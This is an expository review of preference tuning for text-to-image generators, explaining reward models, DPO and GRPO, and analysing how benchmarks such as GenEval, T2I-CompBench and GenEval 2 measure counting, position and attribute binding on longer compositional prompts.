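# Preference-tuned image generators on compositional prompts: how far the gains carry over

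## What are preference tuning and compositional prompts?

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Developers first pretrain it on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further so that its pictures get higher scores from an automatic scorer. This second stage is called preference tuning, and the score is called the reward. The reward often comes from another network trained on people's choices between pictures, which is where the name comes from. It can also come from a program that counts the objects in a picture or reads the lettering in it. The term "preference tuning" covers both, even though the second kind of reward doesn't use human preferences.

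A compositional prompt specifies several objects, attributes, counts or relations, and a picture satisfies it only if all of them are right together. For example, a picture of a black dog and a brown cat doesn't satisfy "a brown dog and a black cat", even though it contains every object and colour mentioned. Generators often make this kind of mistake. Much of the tuning uses short, simple prompts, so it is far from clear that a generator that has learned to get those right will also handle a sentence that combines many objects, colours, numbers and positions.

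### From noise to image

The generators in most tuning experiments are diffusion models or flow-matching models, two closely related designs that learn from images deliberately spoiled with noise. *ConceptAttention* (2025) describes Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, two widely used generators, as rectified-flow models. In that variant of flow matching, the training program blends a real image with random noise along a straight line:

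x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

Here x_0 is the image, x_1 is pure noise, and t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the blend, the value of t and the caption, and predicts the velocity v = x_1 − x_0, which points from the image to the noise. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction. Many older diffusion models predict the noise instead, but *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that the main formulations share a common core, a learned velocity field that carries random noise to plausible images.

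To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, gets a velocity from the network, takes a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which is often tested in this field, takes 40 steps by default. Coarse structure appears first and fine detail later. The prompt steers every step, but no step counts objects or checks that a colour is on the right one. The same prompt gives different pictures from different starting noise, so one may show three giraffes and another four. All preference tuning methods rely on this variation, because it makes some pictures better than others.

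### Reward models

To build a reward model, researchers show a person two images for the same prompt and record which one the person prefers. The reward model is a network that takes one image with its prompt and returns a single number, r. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(first preferred) = sigmoid(r1 − r2), where sigmoid(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

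Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising −log sigmoid(r_winner − r_loser) over all pairs. As Lai and colleagues point out, the formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A PickScore of 22 is therefore meaningful only when compared with another PickScore.

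The rater's reason for the choice is also not recorded. One rater may have preferred the first image for its light, and another because the second image had one giraffe too many, but both choices produce the same label. A reward model trained on such choices therefore gives one overall score that mixes beauty, technical quality and fit to the prompt. This is a general preference reward, which some papers call holistic. A direct check, by contrast, is a reward that tests one stated property, such as the number of objects or the spelling of a word.

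Researchers often use five general rewards. Three are older, from 2023, but are still used both as rewards and as evaluation metrics. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) starts from BLIP, a network that relates images to text, and trains it on 136,892 comparisons covering 8,878 prompts from real users. Hired annotators rated each image for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked all the images for that prompt.

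PickScore is trained on judgements from people who wrote their own prompts. In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) built a web application that showed users two images for each prompt and let them pick one or declare a tie. They used 583,747 of these judgements to fine-tune CLIP-H, a network that turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how well the lists match.

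HPSv2 is based on a CLIP network of the same size. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, gathered 798,090 choices from contractors who weighed fit to the prompt against image quality. Under their written guide, an image that was clearly better in looks and fidelity should win even if the other matched the prompt better.

The newer models start from vision-language models, which can read an image and answer questions about it. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) built *HPSv3* by fine-tuning Qwen2-VL on 1.17 million comparisons. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair on aesthetics, match to the prompt and overall coherence, except for the pairs taken from users of the image service Midjourney. The network outputs a mean and a spread instead of a single number, and the training loss averages the Bradley-Terry probability over that spread, which reduces the harm from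 pairs on which annotators disagree.

UnifiedReward departs further from the recipe. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 236,000 examples that cover both generating and understanding images and videos. The resulting model outputs its judgment as text, either a ranking of two images or a score for one. For some of the training images, annotators also marked whether each element of the prompt was present, which gives more detail than an overall preference. The evidence on how accurately any of these models judges counts and positions is mostly discouraging.

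### Putting a reward to work

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes n images for a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Kirstain and colleagues varied the starting noise and added stock phrases to the prompt, then used PickScore to choose an image. Human raters preferred its choices to the plain generator's images with a win rate of 71.4%. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to select from 64 candidates, but they considered generating and filtering too expensive for practical use, since every discarded image takes compute to generate. Best-of-n selection also can't return a correct image when none of the n candidates is correct.

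Direct preference optimisation (DPO) changes the generator itself, and it works on pairs of images without consulting a reward model during training. Each pair has a winner and a loser for the same prompt. Write p_new for the probability that the model in training gives to an image, and p_old for the probability under a frozen copy of the original. DPO then minimises

−log sigmoid( β · [ log(p_new(winner) / p_old(winner)) − log(p_new(loser) / p_old(loser)) ] )

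This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with β · log(p_new / p_old) in place of the reward. For diffusion models, the probability of a finished image takes a great deal of computation, because countless denoising paths could have led to it. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) summarises the standard solution, Diffusion-DPO. It replaces the loss with an upper bound that needs only single denoising steps, and approximates the probabilities of those steps using ordinary denoising errors. In practice, the program adds noise to both images and compares how well the new and old models remove it. The loss falls when the new model removes noise better than the old one from the winner and worse from the loser.

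The preference pairs can come from people. *Linear-DPO* (2026) names Pick-a-Pic v2, with 851,293 pairs, as the standard dataset for this work, and notes that its images came from early generators such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. A newer generator tuned on these pairs is therefore trained on mistakes it may not make itself. Researchers can also create new pairs with a reward model. Wang and colleagues had the generator produce ten candidates per prompt, used UnifiedReward to compare them in pairs, and kept the highest-scoring winner and the lowest-scoring loser as the training pair.

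Another approach uses the reward model's gradient. Because the reward model is itself a neural network, the program can calculate how a small change in the image would change the score, and use this gradient to adjust the generator's weights. ReFL, which Xu and colleagues proposed alongside ImageReward, runs most of the denoising without tracking gradients. It stops at a random step between the 30th and the 40th of 40, predicts the finished image from there, scores it, and sends the gradient back through that one step. It stops this late because ImageReward's scores did not reliably separate good images from bad ones before about step 30. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) sent the gradient through the entire sampling procedure, and also described variants that need less computation because they send it through only part of the procedure. All of these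 methods require a reward that responds smoothly to small changes in the image, unlike a count of objects, which jumps from three to four.

Online reinforcement learning has no such requirement. The generator makes images, the reward scores them, training adjusts the generator slightly, and the cycle repeats with images from the adjusted model. An early example was DDPO, from *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) describes each denoising step as one decision, with a reward only at the end, for the finished image. The learning rule then raises the probability of the decisions that led to high rewards. It uses only the reward's value, so the reward can come from an object detector or a text reader as well as from a neural score.

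Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. A high reward may only mean that the prompt was easy, so the algorithm needs a baseline for what to expect. Earlier methods trained a second network to estimate it. GRPO makes a group of G images for the same prompt and takes the group's own average. The advantage of image i is

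A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, …, R_G)) / std(R_1, …, R_G)

so it measures how many standard deviations the image lies above or below its siblings. Suppose that a check gives 1 for a correct image and 0 otherwise, and that one image in a group of four is correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct image gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the group teaches the model nothing. The same happens if all four succeed. Prompts that the generator always gets wrong are therefore useless for training under an all-or-nothing reward, and one that gives partial credit can still separate the near misses from the rest.

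Flow-matching models had to be adapted for this kind of tuning because their sampling is deterministic. The starting noise fully determines the picture, so there are no random choices for training to make more or less probable. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a little fresh noise at every step while keeping the overall distribution of images at each noise level the same. It also uses 10 denoising steps instead of 40 when collecting training images, but keeps all 40 for actual use. The training images were rougher but still informative, and training ran more than four times faster.

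### The penalty for drifting

A generator under pressure to raise a score will find whatever raises it, including things nobody wanted. Raising the reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure is reward hacking. The usual defence is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Training then maximises

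average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ original model)

and β sets the price of drifting. With a small β, according to Lai and colleagues, the reward dominates, diversity shrinks and hacking becomes more likely; with a large β the model stays close to the original and gains little. DPO comes from the same objective, and its β plays the same part.

The objective also has an exact solution, in which an image's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). The ideal tuned model therefore reweights images the original could already produce. If the original almost never draws six giraffes, such images become common only if their reward is large or β is small. Real training only approximates this solution, and the network can generalise from one prompt to another in ways the formula does not describe. Still, the formula gives a reason to expect smaller gains on prompts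 where the original model rarely succeeds.

Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without the penalty. When the reward was a direct check of objects, colours, counts and positions, both versions reached the same accuracy. But on a separate set of varied prompts, an automatic measure of image quality called DeQA fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty, and only to 4.01 with it. When the reward was PickScore, quality held up either way, but without the penalty the images converged on a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. Training took longer with the penalty.

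### Four skills and four kinds of transfer

Counting means drawing the stated number of objects, as in "a photo of four giraffes". Spatial relations are the positions of objects relative to each other, as in "a photo of a bench left of a bear". Attribute binding means giving each object the attributes the prompt assigns to it. For "a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign", the colours must not swap or bleed into each other. Text rendering means putting legible, correctly spelled words into the picture, as in "a sign that says 'open'". Benchmarks exist for all four, and the first three examples come from the prompts that Liu and colleagues used to compare models.

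Ordinary requests mix these skills. Wang and colleagues illustrate a prompt for an opened magic book on the left, a much larger crystal ball on the right, and a seven-word sentence on the ball. It is useful to split such prompts into atoms, the smallest parts that can be checked separately. Each atom is an object, an attribute, a count or a relation. The prompt with the giraffe and the stop sign has two objects and two colours, which makes four atoms. The prompt with the book and the ball has more, and one wrong letter on the ball is enough for the image to fail the prompt as a whole.

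Transfer is improvement on prompts unlike those in the tuning set. Early experiments provided little evidence about it. To compare DDPO with another method, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* tuned a model on only four prompts, including "a green colored rabbit" and "four wolves in the park". If a model draws wolves better after training on the wolf prompt, it may only have learned that one picture. Prompts can also differ from the tuning set in several ways, which are easy to confuse.

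The mildest change is to put new objects in a familiar sentence. Liu and colleagues tested this by tuning on 60 classes of object and evaluating on 20 others. Success would suggest that the skill doesn't depend on particular nouns. The same team also tuned on two, three and four objects and then tested five and six. This is a bigger change because the numbers themselves are absent from tuning, so success would suggest something closer to a general ability to count, which is a much stronger claim.

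A prompt may also contain more atoms than any in the tuning set, even if each is familiar, and its wording may be freer than a template allows. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects difficult prompts that real users submitted to a public comparison site. It breaks each prompt, about 430 words long on average, into roughly 30 yes-or-no questions. Compared with "a photo of a bench left of a bear", such a prompt has many more atoms and much looser wording, and it probably includes unfamiliar objects. Any of these differences could explain why a generator fails on it. If tuning improves the result, the gains have carried over in the way that matters most to users, but we can't tell from the score alone which obstacle the tuning removed.

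## How is success on compositional prompts measured, and how fast does it fall as prompts grow?

Benchmarks for compositional prompts check stated properties one at a time, such as the number of objects or the colour of each, because a single score for a whole image doesn't show which part of the prompt the generator got wrong. A benchmark pairs a fixed list of prompts with a judge, the model or program that decides whether an image satisfies its prompt. Over time, the prompts become too easy, and the judge makes more mistakes as generated images look less like those it was trained on.

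### GenEval

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) has been a standard test of these skills since it came out. It has 553 prompts, made by randomly filling in a template for each of six categories. The prompts draw on 80 kinds of object, 11 basic colours, the numbers two to four, and the positions left, right, above and below.

| Category | Prompts | Template | Atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
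| Single object | 80 | a photo of a [object] | 1 |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a [A] and a [B] | 2 |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of [number] [objects] | 2 |
| Colours | 94 | a photo of a [colour] [object] | 2 |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a [A] [position] a [B] | 3 |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a [colour] [A] and a [colour] [B] | 4 |

GenEval first runs an object detector called Mask2Former, trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes. The detector draws a box around each object it finds, traces the object's outline, and assigns a confidence between 0 and 1. GenEval normally keeps detections with confidence above 0.3. For counting, it raises the threshold to 0.9 because the detector tends to add spurious low-confidence boxes when several objects of one kind appear together. This change raised Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects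 for chance, from 0.37 to 0.65 on the counting prompts.

The next step depends on the category. For counting, the program compares the number of boxes with the number in the prompt. For colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and gives the result to the image-text network CLIP, which chooses among captions such as "a photo of a red car" and "a photo of a blue car". For position, the program compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them. An image passes only if it gets everything in its prompt right.

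Ghosh and colleagues generated four images per prompt, averaged the results within each of six categories, and then averaged the categories with equal weight. Drawing a single object therefore counts as much as position, even though scores on it were already around 0.97 in 2023. A generator that improves by 30 points on position alone gains only 5 points overall.

At the time, the judge matched human annotators on 83% of 1,200 images, close to the 88% agreement between pairs of annotators. CLIPScore, which measures the overall similarity of image and prompt, matched annotators 80% of the time on average but was 22 points worse than GenEval on counting. The best generator tested, IF-XL, scored 0.61 overall. No generator scored above 0.15 on position or 0.35 on attribute binding. Ghosh and colleagues also reported that objects with holes caused errors in the colour check, overlapping objects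 of one kind merged into a single box, and the detector had trouble with clip art.

### T2I-CompBench

GenEval's prompts have at most four atoms and always follow a template. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2023) aimed for more variety in *T2I-CompBench*, which has 6,000 prompts in six sub-categories. Three test attribute binding (colour, shape and texture), and the others cover spatial relations, non-spatial relations such as "watching" or "holding", and complex compositions. Each sub-category has 700 training prompts and 300 test prompts. Most attribute prompts follow the pattern "a red flower and a yellow vase", and a fifth use natural wording. The colour prompts come partly from older datasets and partly from ChatGPT, which also wrote the non-spatial and complex prompts. The attribute test prompts include adjective-noun pairs that are absent from the training prompts, which provides a small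 test of transfer. An extended version, T2I-CompBench++, adds counting and depth relations such as "behind", bringing the total to 8,000 prompts in eight sub-categories.

No single scorer worked well for every category, so the benchmark uses several. For attribute binding, a program splits the prompt into phrases, asks a question-answering version of BLIP about each one (for example, "a green bench?" and "a red car?"), and multiplies the probabilities of "yes". For spatial relations, a detector called UniDet finds both objects and the program compares the centres of their boxes. One object counts as left of another only if the horizontal distance is larger than the vertical one and the boxes barely overlap. The depth relations also use a network that estimates how far away each object is. For non-spatial relations, the original benchmark used CLIPScore, but the extended version found that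 GPT-4V, a general vision-language model, agreed better with people's judgments. For complex prompts, the standard score is the average of CLIPScore, the BLIP score and the UniDet score.

The counting score gives partial credit. If a prompt asks for three plates and three pens, an image gets a quarter of a point for each kind of object present and another quarter for each correct count. A picture with one plate and one pen scores 0.5, although both counts are wrong. Stable Diffusion 3 scores 0.62 on counting and 0.81 on colour, but we can't tell from these scores which skill is stronger, because the colour score multiplies probabilities and the counting score adds up partial successes.

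Huang and colleagues checked the scorers against human ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For the BLIP score, tau was 0.63 for colour but 0.27 for shape. For UniDet, it was 0.48 for spatial relations and 0.43 for counting. For complex prompts, it was 0.28 for the three-part average and 0.51 for GPT-4V. The standard scorers' agreement with human ratings is thus close to its lowest on the prompts that combine the most skills, so small score differences on those prompts deserve little trust.

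*WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares test sets and confirms that neither benchmark covers text rendering. Text rendering has its own benchmarks, which mostly use a text recogniser to read the words in the image.

### Benchmark drift

By 2025, the images that generators produced had changed, but GenEval still used the same judge to score them. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) audited that judge in *GenEval 2*, using eight generators released between 2022 and 2025. They made one image per prompt with each generator, and for six of the generators they made a second set from prompts that a language model had expanded into detailed descriptions. Three people judged each image, giving 23,226 annotations. The annotators answered separate questions about whether the image matched the prompt and whether it was well drawn, so an ugly image could still count as correct.

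Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest generator, scored 44.8% with GenEval's judge and 42.5% with human raters. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the newest, scored 75.4% with the judge and 93.1% with human raters, a gap of 17.7 points. Qwen-Image scored six points above Gemini on GenEval, but human raters put Gemini slightly ahead.

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift, meaning that a fixed judge agrees less with human judgment as the images it assesses change. In one of their examples, the generator Bagel drew a plain, easily recognisable dining table, but the detector labelled it a bench and the image failed. COCO photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. In another example, the detector mistook a toothbrush, correctly placed above a bus, for a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes are in bathrooms and its birds are in the sky. The position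 rule also causes errors. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table is likely to fail because the suitcase overlaps the table's box.

Drift may not explain the whole gap, because the judge probably scored some generators too low from the start. In the original 2023 results, people gave IF-XL 0.72 and the judge gave it 0.61. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the scores were 0.57 and 0.50. Annotators in the two studies answered different questions, which could explain why the studies disagree about Stable Diffusion 2.1.

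The audit also found that GenEval is saturated, meaning that the best generators have almost no room left to improve on it. With rewritten prompts, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the images from the four leading generators. The judge's scores for the same images were lower, from 79.6% to 87.2%, which made the remaining room look larger than it was. For Qwen-Image, the judge's score was 87.2% and the human score was 94.8%, so more than half of the apparent room was due to the judge's errors.

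This makes the usual claim of a 2 to 3 point gain on GenEval hard to interpret. The new generator may have corrected some real mistakes, or it may draw the same content in a way that the detector recognises more easily. Ghosh and colleagues found that a generator's overall score varied by about one point between random seeds, so the difference between two generators would vary by about 1.4 points by chance. A 2-point gain is not much larger than that.

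Developers can also tailor their systems to the benchmark's judge. The instructions for the prompt rewriter in *Lens* (2026), a report on a new generator, list what scores well with GenEval's detector and colour check and call for a prompt that is easy to render "in a way that GenEval can verify". This may well produce clearer pictures, but it makes the score a weaker measure of how the generator handles ordinary requests. The same caution applies even more strongly to generators tuned on GenEval's own judge.

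Recent scores suggest that GenEval no longer ranks leading generators reliably. *Mage-Flow* (2026) lists GenEval scores of 0.87 for Qwen-Image and 0.83 for Google's Nano Banana Pro. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators rated how well images matched a different and more varied set of prompts, and gave Qwen-Image 3.04 out of 10 and Nano Banana Pro 8.65. The prompts differ too much for this to be a direct test of GenEval's judge, but for these two models, the higher GenEval score didn't go with better results on demanding prompts.

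### GenEval 2 and its two averages

GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' replacement for GenEval, keeps the templates but makes the prompts longer. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 atoms. The vocabulary contains 40 objects, half of them from outside COCO, and 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns). It also has six positions, now including "in front of" and "behind", three verbs ("chasing", "playing with" and "jumping over"), and the numbers two to seven. The words "a" and "and" don't count as atoms, so "two metal toys" has three atoms and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten.

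The templates combine words at random, which produces some odd scenes. A generator therefore can't score well by reproducing familiar photographs, but its scores may understate its success on the more ordinary scenes people usually request.

The benchmark's scoring method, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question per atom. For "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", it asks how many bicycles there are, what colour they are, whether they are in front of the cows, and so on, seven questions in all. The judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, doesn't simply pass or fail each answer. Soft-TIFA records the probability p_k that the judge gives to the correct answer for atom k, and combines the n probabilities in one of two ways:

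AM = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n) / n

GM = (p_1 · p_2 · … · p_n)^(1/n)

The arithmetic mean (AM) estimates the share of atoms the image gets right. The geometric mean (GM) is meant to reflect whether the image matches the whole prompt, because it falls sharply if any one probability is close to zero. In the example with the bicycles and cows, both counts were wrong, and the judge gave the correct numbers probabilities below one in ten million. The other five atoms each got 0.99. The AM was 0.71 and the GM was 0.01.

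VQAScore, an earlier method, gives the judge model a single question, "Does this image show…?" followed by the whole prompt, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Kamath and colleagues calculated how often each method gave a higher score to an image that people had accepted than to one they had rejected. With Qwen3-VL as the judge, the GM did so for 94.5% of pairs, the AM for 93.0% and VQAScore for 92.4%. The advantage was larger with older judges, such as Qwen2-VL from 2024, with which the GM scored 93.0% and VQAScore 87.0%. With GPT-4o, however, VQAScore was slightly ahead, at 91.2% against 90.6%. VQAScore also lost accuracy on generators released after its judge, while Soft-TIFA held up better, possibly because a question about one atom depends less on the style of the picture.

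Verbs are a weak spot. Averaged over the four leading generators, people accepted 65.0% of the verb atoms and Soft-TIFA gave them 31.4.

The GM also can't be read as the percentage of prompts that the generator got right, because it depends on how much probability the judge gives the correct answer for each atom. Suppose that a seven-atom image has one mistake and the judge is certain about the other six atoms. If the judge gives the correct answer for the seventh a probability of 0.01, the GM is 0.01^(1/7), or about 0.52. If it gives 0.00000008, the GM is about 0.10. A person would fail the image in both cases. In practice, the GM runs higher than human judgment. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image it was 44.6, while people found 31.0% of the prompts fully correct. The AM was much closer to its human counterpart, at 82.8 against 84.4. A paper that reports only "GenEval 2 accuracy" is therefore ambiguous,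 since the same images can score 83 or 45 depending on which mean was used.

### Human results on GenEval 2

Human annotators also judged the images atom by atom for half of the benchmark's prompts, with one annotator per image. In a pilot with 200 images, all three annotators agreed 91% of the time. The table shows the results alongside those from the GenEval audit. All figures are percentages, measured without prompt rewriting.

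| Generator | GenEval, by its judge | GenEval, by people | GenEval 2, atoms right | GenEval 2, prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 4.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8 | 75.2 | 64.5 | 14.0 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 | 67.8 | 14.3 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 15.3 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 | 71.7 | 16.0 |
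| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 | 82.0 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 | 84.4 | 31.0 |

Qwen-Image satisfies 92.4% of GenEval's short prompts but only 26.8% of the longer ones in GenEval 2. Part of that drop comes from larger object counts and stranger scenes. The model still gets most of the individual elements in the longer prompts right.

Rewriting the prompts improved scores without any change to the generators. Qwen-Image rose to 85.3% of atoms and 35.8% of prompts, the best prompt-level result in the study. Flux.1-dev's prompt-level score almost doubled, from 15.3% to 29.5%, while Gemini's barely changed. Rewriting can have a similar effect on the original GenEval. In *PE-OPSD* (2026), having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompts raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score from 0.628 to 0.743, and its position score from 0.223 to 0.603. A comparison between a tuned generator and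 its original is therefore only fair if both get the same prompts, rewritten or not.

The skills differ widely. The next table shows the percentage of atoms that people accepted, again without rewriting.

| Generator | Object | Attribute | Count | Position | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux.1-dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Bagel | 92.9 | 75.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 |
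| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 |

The best generators almost never leave out an object, but they get counts wrong about 30% of the time and positions wrong 30% to 40% of the time. Many of their attribute errors are binding errors, in which an attribute appears on the wrong object. Training with a reward that only checks whether the named objects are present would therefore improve these generators very little.

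### Scores from 2026

*Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports a GM of 84.3 over all 800 GenEval 2 prompts, far above the 44.6 of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. An agent produced that score by planning, generating and editing several images before submitting one, so it isn't comparable with a generator's single attempt. The scores computed while the agent was running also match the official ones to within a millionth of a point, which suggests that the agent relied on the benchmark's own judge. If so, some of its gain may come from satisfying that particular judge.

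*Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports both means and has a second, unrelated judge answer the same questions. It also estimates that, with one image per prompt, the GM varies by chance by about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. The difference between two such runs would vary by roughly 1.8 and 3.4 points, so a 2-point gain on GenEval 2 measured with one image per prompt may be due to chance. Averaging four images per prompt halves the noise. *PE-OPSD* also reports both means, with separate results for objects, attributes, counts, positions and verbs.

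*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a harder test, gives the most detailed results for the newest commercial generators. Its 801 prompts set strict constraints, such as 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The strict score requires an image to meet every hard constraint in the prompt, and the relaxed score gives partial credit. The two scores are related much as prompt-level and atom-level accuracy are.

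| Generator | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 40.0 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 29.6 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| FLUX.2 dev | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 1.0 | 4.5 |

These prompts were chosen to be hard, and many need calculation or knowledge as well as composition, so the low scores don't mean that the newest generators fail at everyday requests. Rewriting the prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol again helped, raising GPT-Image-2.5's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, though it did worse on spatial reasoning. The language model can presumably work out which numbers the dice should show before the generator draws them. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote a program to draw each picture, reached a strict score of 40.5, but its pictures were less attractive than those from the leading image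 generators. Code can place exactly 35 objects by repeating a command 35 times, and an ordinary image generator has no equivalent method.

GenOlympiad also shows that vision-language models are unreliable when simply asked about a difficult picture. On 117 hard questions, the direct answers agreed with people's 68.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 91.5% when the judge first had to draw boxes or guide lines on the image and a program then did the counting or measuring. GenEval 2 uses direct questions for counting, but only for numbers up to seven, which are easier for a vision-language model. A judge that works at that range may not work for larger counts, such as 35 dice.

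### From atoms to whole prompts

It may seem strange that a generator can get 85.3% of the atoms right and only 35.8% of the prompts. A simple calculation shows that a gap of this size is to be expected. Suppose that every atom comes out right with the same probability p, regardless of the others. A prompt with n atoms is then fully right with probability p^n. GenEval 2 has equally many prompts of each length, so the expected share of correct prompts is

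(p^3 + p^4 + … + p^10) / 8

With p = 0.853, the probability of getting every atom right is 62% for three atoms and 20% for ten, and the average is 38.0%. People found 35.8% in about 400 images. The standard error of that figure is 2.4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The agreement is weaker when we look at each length separately. The human results by length are for prompts that were not rewritten, where p was 0.820 for Qwen-Image and 0.844 for Gemini. All values are percentages of prompts that were fully right.

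| Atoms | Qwen-Image, observed | Qwen-Image, calculated | Gemini, observed | Gemini, calculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58 | 55 | 58 | 60 |
| 4 | 46 | 45 | 58 | 51 |
| 5 | 40 | 37 | 42 | 43 |
| 6 | 34 | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| 7 | 10 | 25 | 18 | 31 |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 26 |
| 9 | 4 | 17 | 12 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 14 | 4 | 18 |

The calculation fits well up to six atoms, but both generators do much worse than it predicts at nine and ten. Each observed value comes from about 50 images, so one image changes it by about two percentage points, and Qwen-Image's dip at seven atoms may be partly due to chance.

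The calculation doesn't account for some atoms being harder than others. GenEval 2's template has room for three objects, each with a count and an attribute, and two relations between them. A ten-atom prompt fills ten of these eleven places, so it must include counts and relations, the skills that fail most often. To allow for this, we can multiply Qwen-Image's accuracies for the separate skills. For the prompt with the flamingos, the sheep and the croissants, that gives about 13%, or six or seven successes in 50 attempts, but people accepted only one image in 50 at that length. So the mix of skills doesn't seem to fully explain the low success rate, and individual atoms probably become harder to get right when the picture has to contain more of them. For example, seven flamingos may be harder to draw when five croissants also have to fit.

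Mistakes also often occur together, but the calculation treats them as unrelated. If the cows are missing from a picture, their number, material and position are wrong too, so four wrong atoms spoil one picture instead of as many as four. This clustering makes whole-prompt accuracy higher than the formula predicts. It may explain why Flux.1-dev, which leaves out objects more often, got 15.3% of its prompts right when its atom accuracy of 67.0% implies only 10.9%. Crowding has the opposite effect, so the close match for Qwen-Image with rewriting could be partly due to the two cancelling out.

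Even so, the formula is a useful guide to what tuning could achieve. Raising p by less than 5 points, from 0.853 to 0.90, would lift the expected share of correct prompts by about 14 points, from 38% to about 52%. Getting 90% of the prompts right would take an atom accuracy of roughly 98.4%. The gain also depends on which atoms improve. In a prompt with two counts, raising counting accuracy from 70% to 85% would make success almost one and a half times as likely, if the atoms were independent. Qwen-Image already draws 99% of objects, so making its objects perfect would raise the chance of success on a three-object prompt by less than 3%.

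## Do general preference rewards improve counting, position and attribute binding?

A general preference reward gives no separate credit for a correct count or position. Tuning on one can improve these skills only if images with the right content also tend to get higher overall scores and the tuning method makes use of that tendency. Recent experiments show that this sometimes happens. On GenEval's short template prompts, the best combination of reward and method raised counting by 11 points and attribute binding by 12. Other methods using the same reward had little effect or made the generator worse. No combination raised position by more than 6 points.

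### Early experiments on unseen prompts

The first attempts used very simple prompts. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) combined nine colours, the numbers one to six, eight backgrounds and 25 objects into about 2,700 prompts, such as "two green dogs in a city". Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated about 27,500 images from these prompts, and labellers marked whether each image matched its prompt. The labellers marked 70.4% of the images for colour prompts as matching, but only 34.4% of those for counting prompts.

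A small network learned to predict these labels, and the generator then trained on its own images, each weighted by the network's score. Nine raters compared the tuned and original generators on 120 prompts, half of which named objects absent from the labelled data. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of the nine thought that the tuned generator matched the prompt better. The main ratings combine familiar and unfamiliar objects, so it isn't clear how much of the gain carried over to the unfamiliar ones. In the sample images of wolves, one of the unfamiliar objects, the counts improved but were still sometimes wrong, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

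The labellers for this reward judged only whether the image fitted the prompt, so their labels were closer to a direct check than the choices behind PickScore or ImageReward were. This means the reward was also not a general preference reward in the usual sense.

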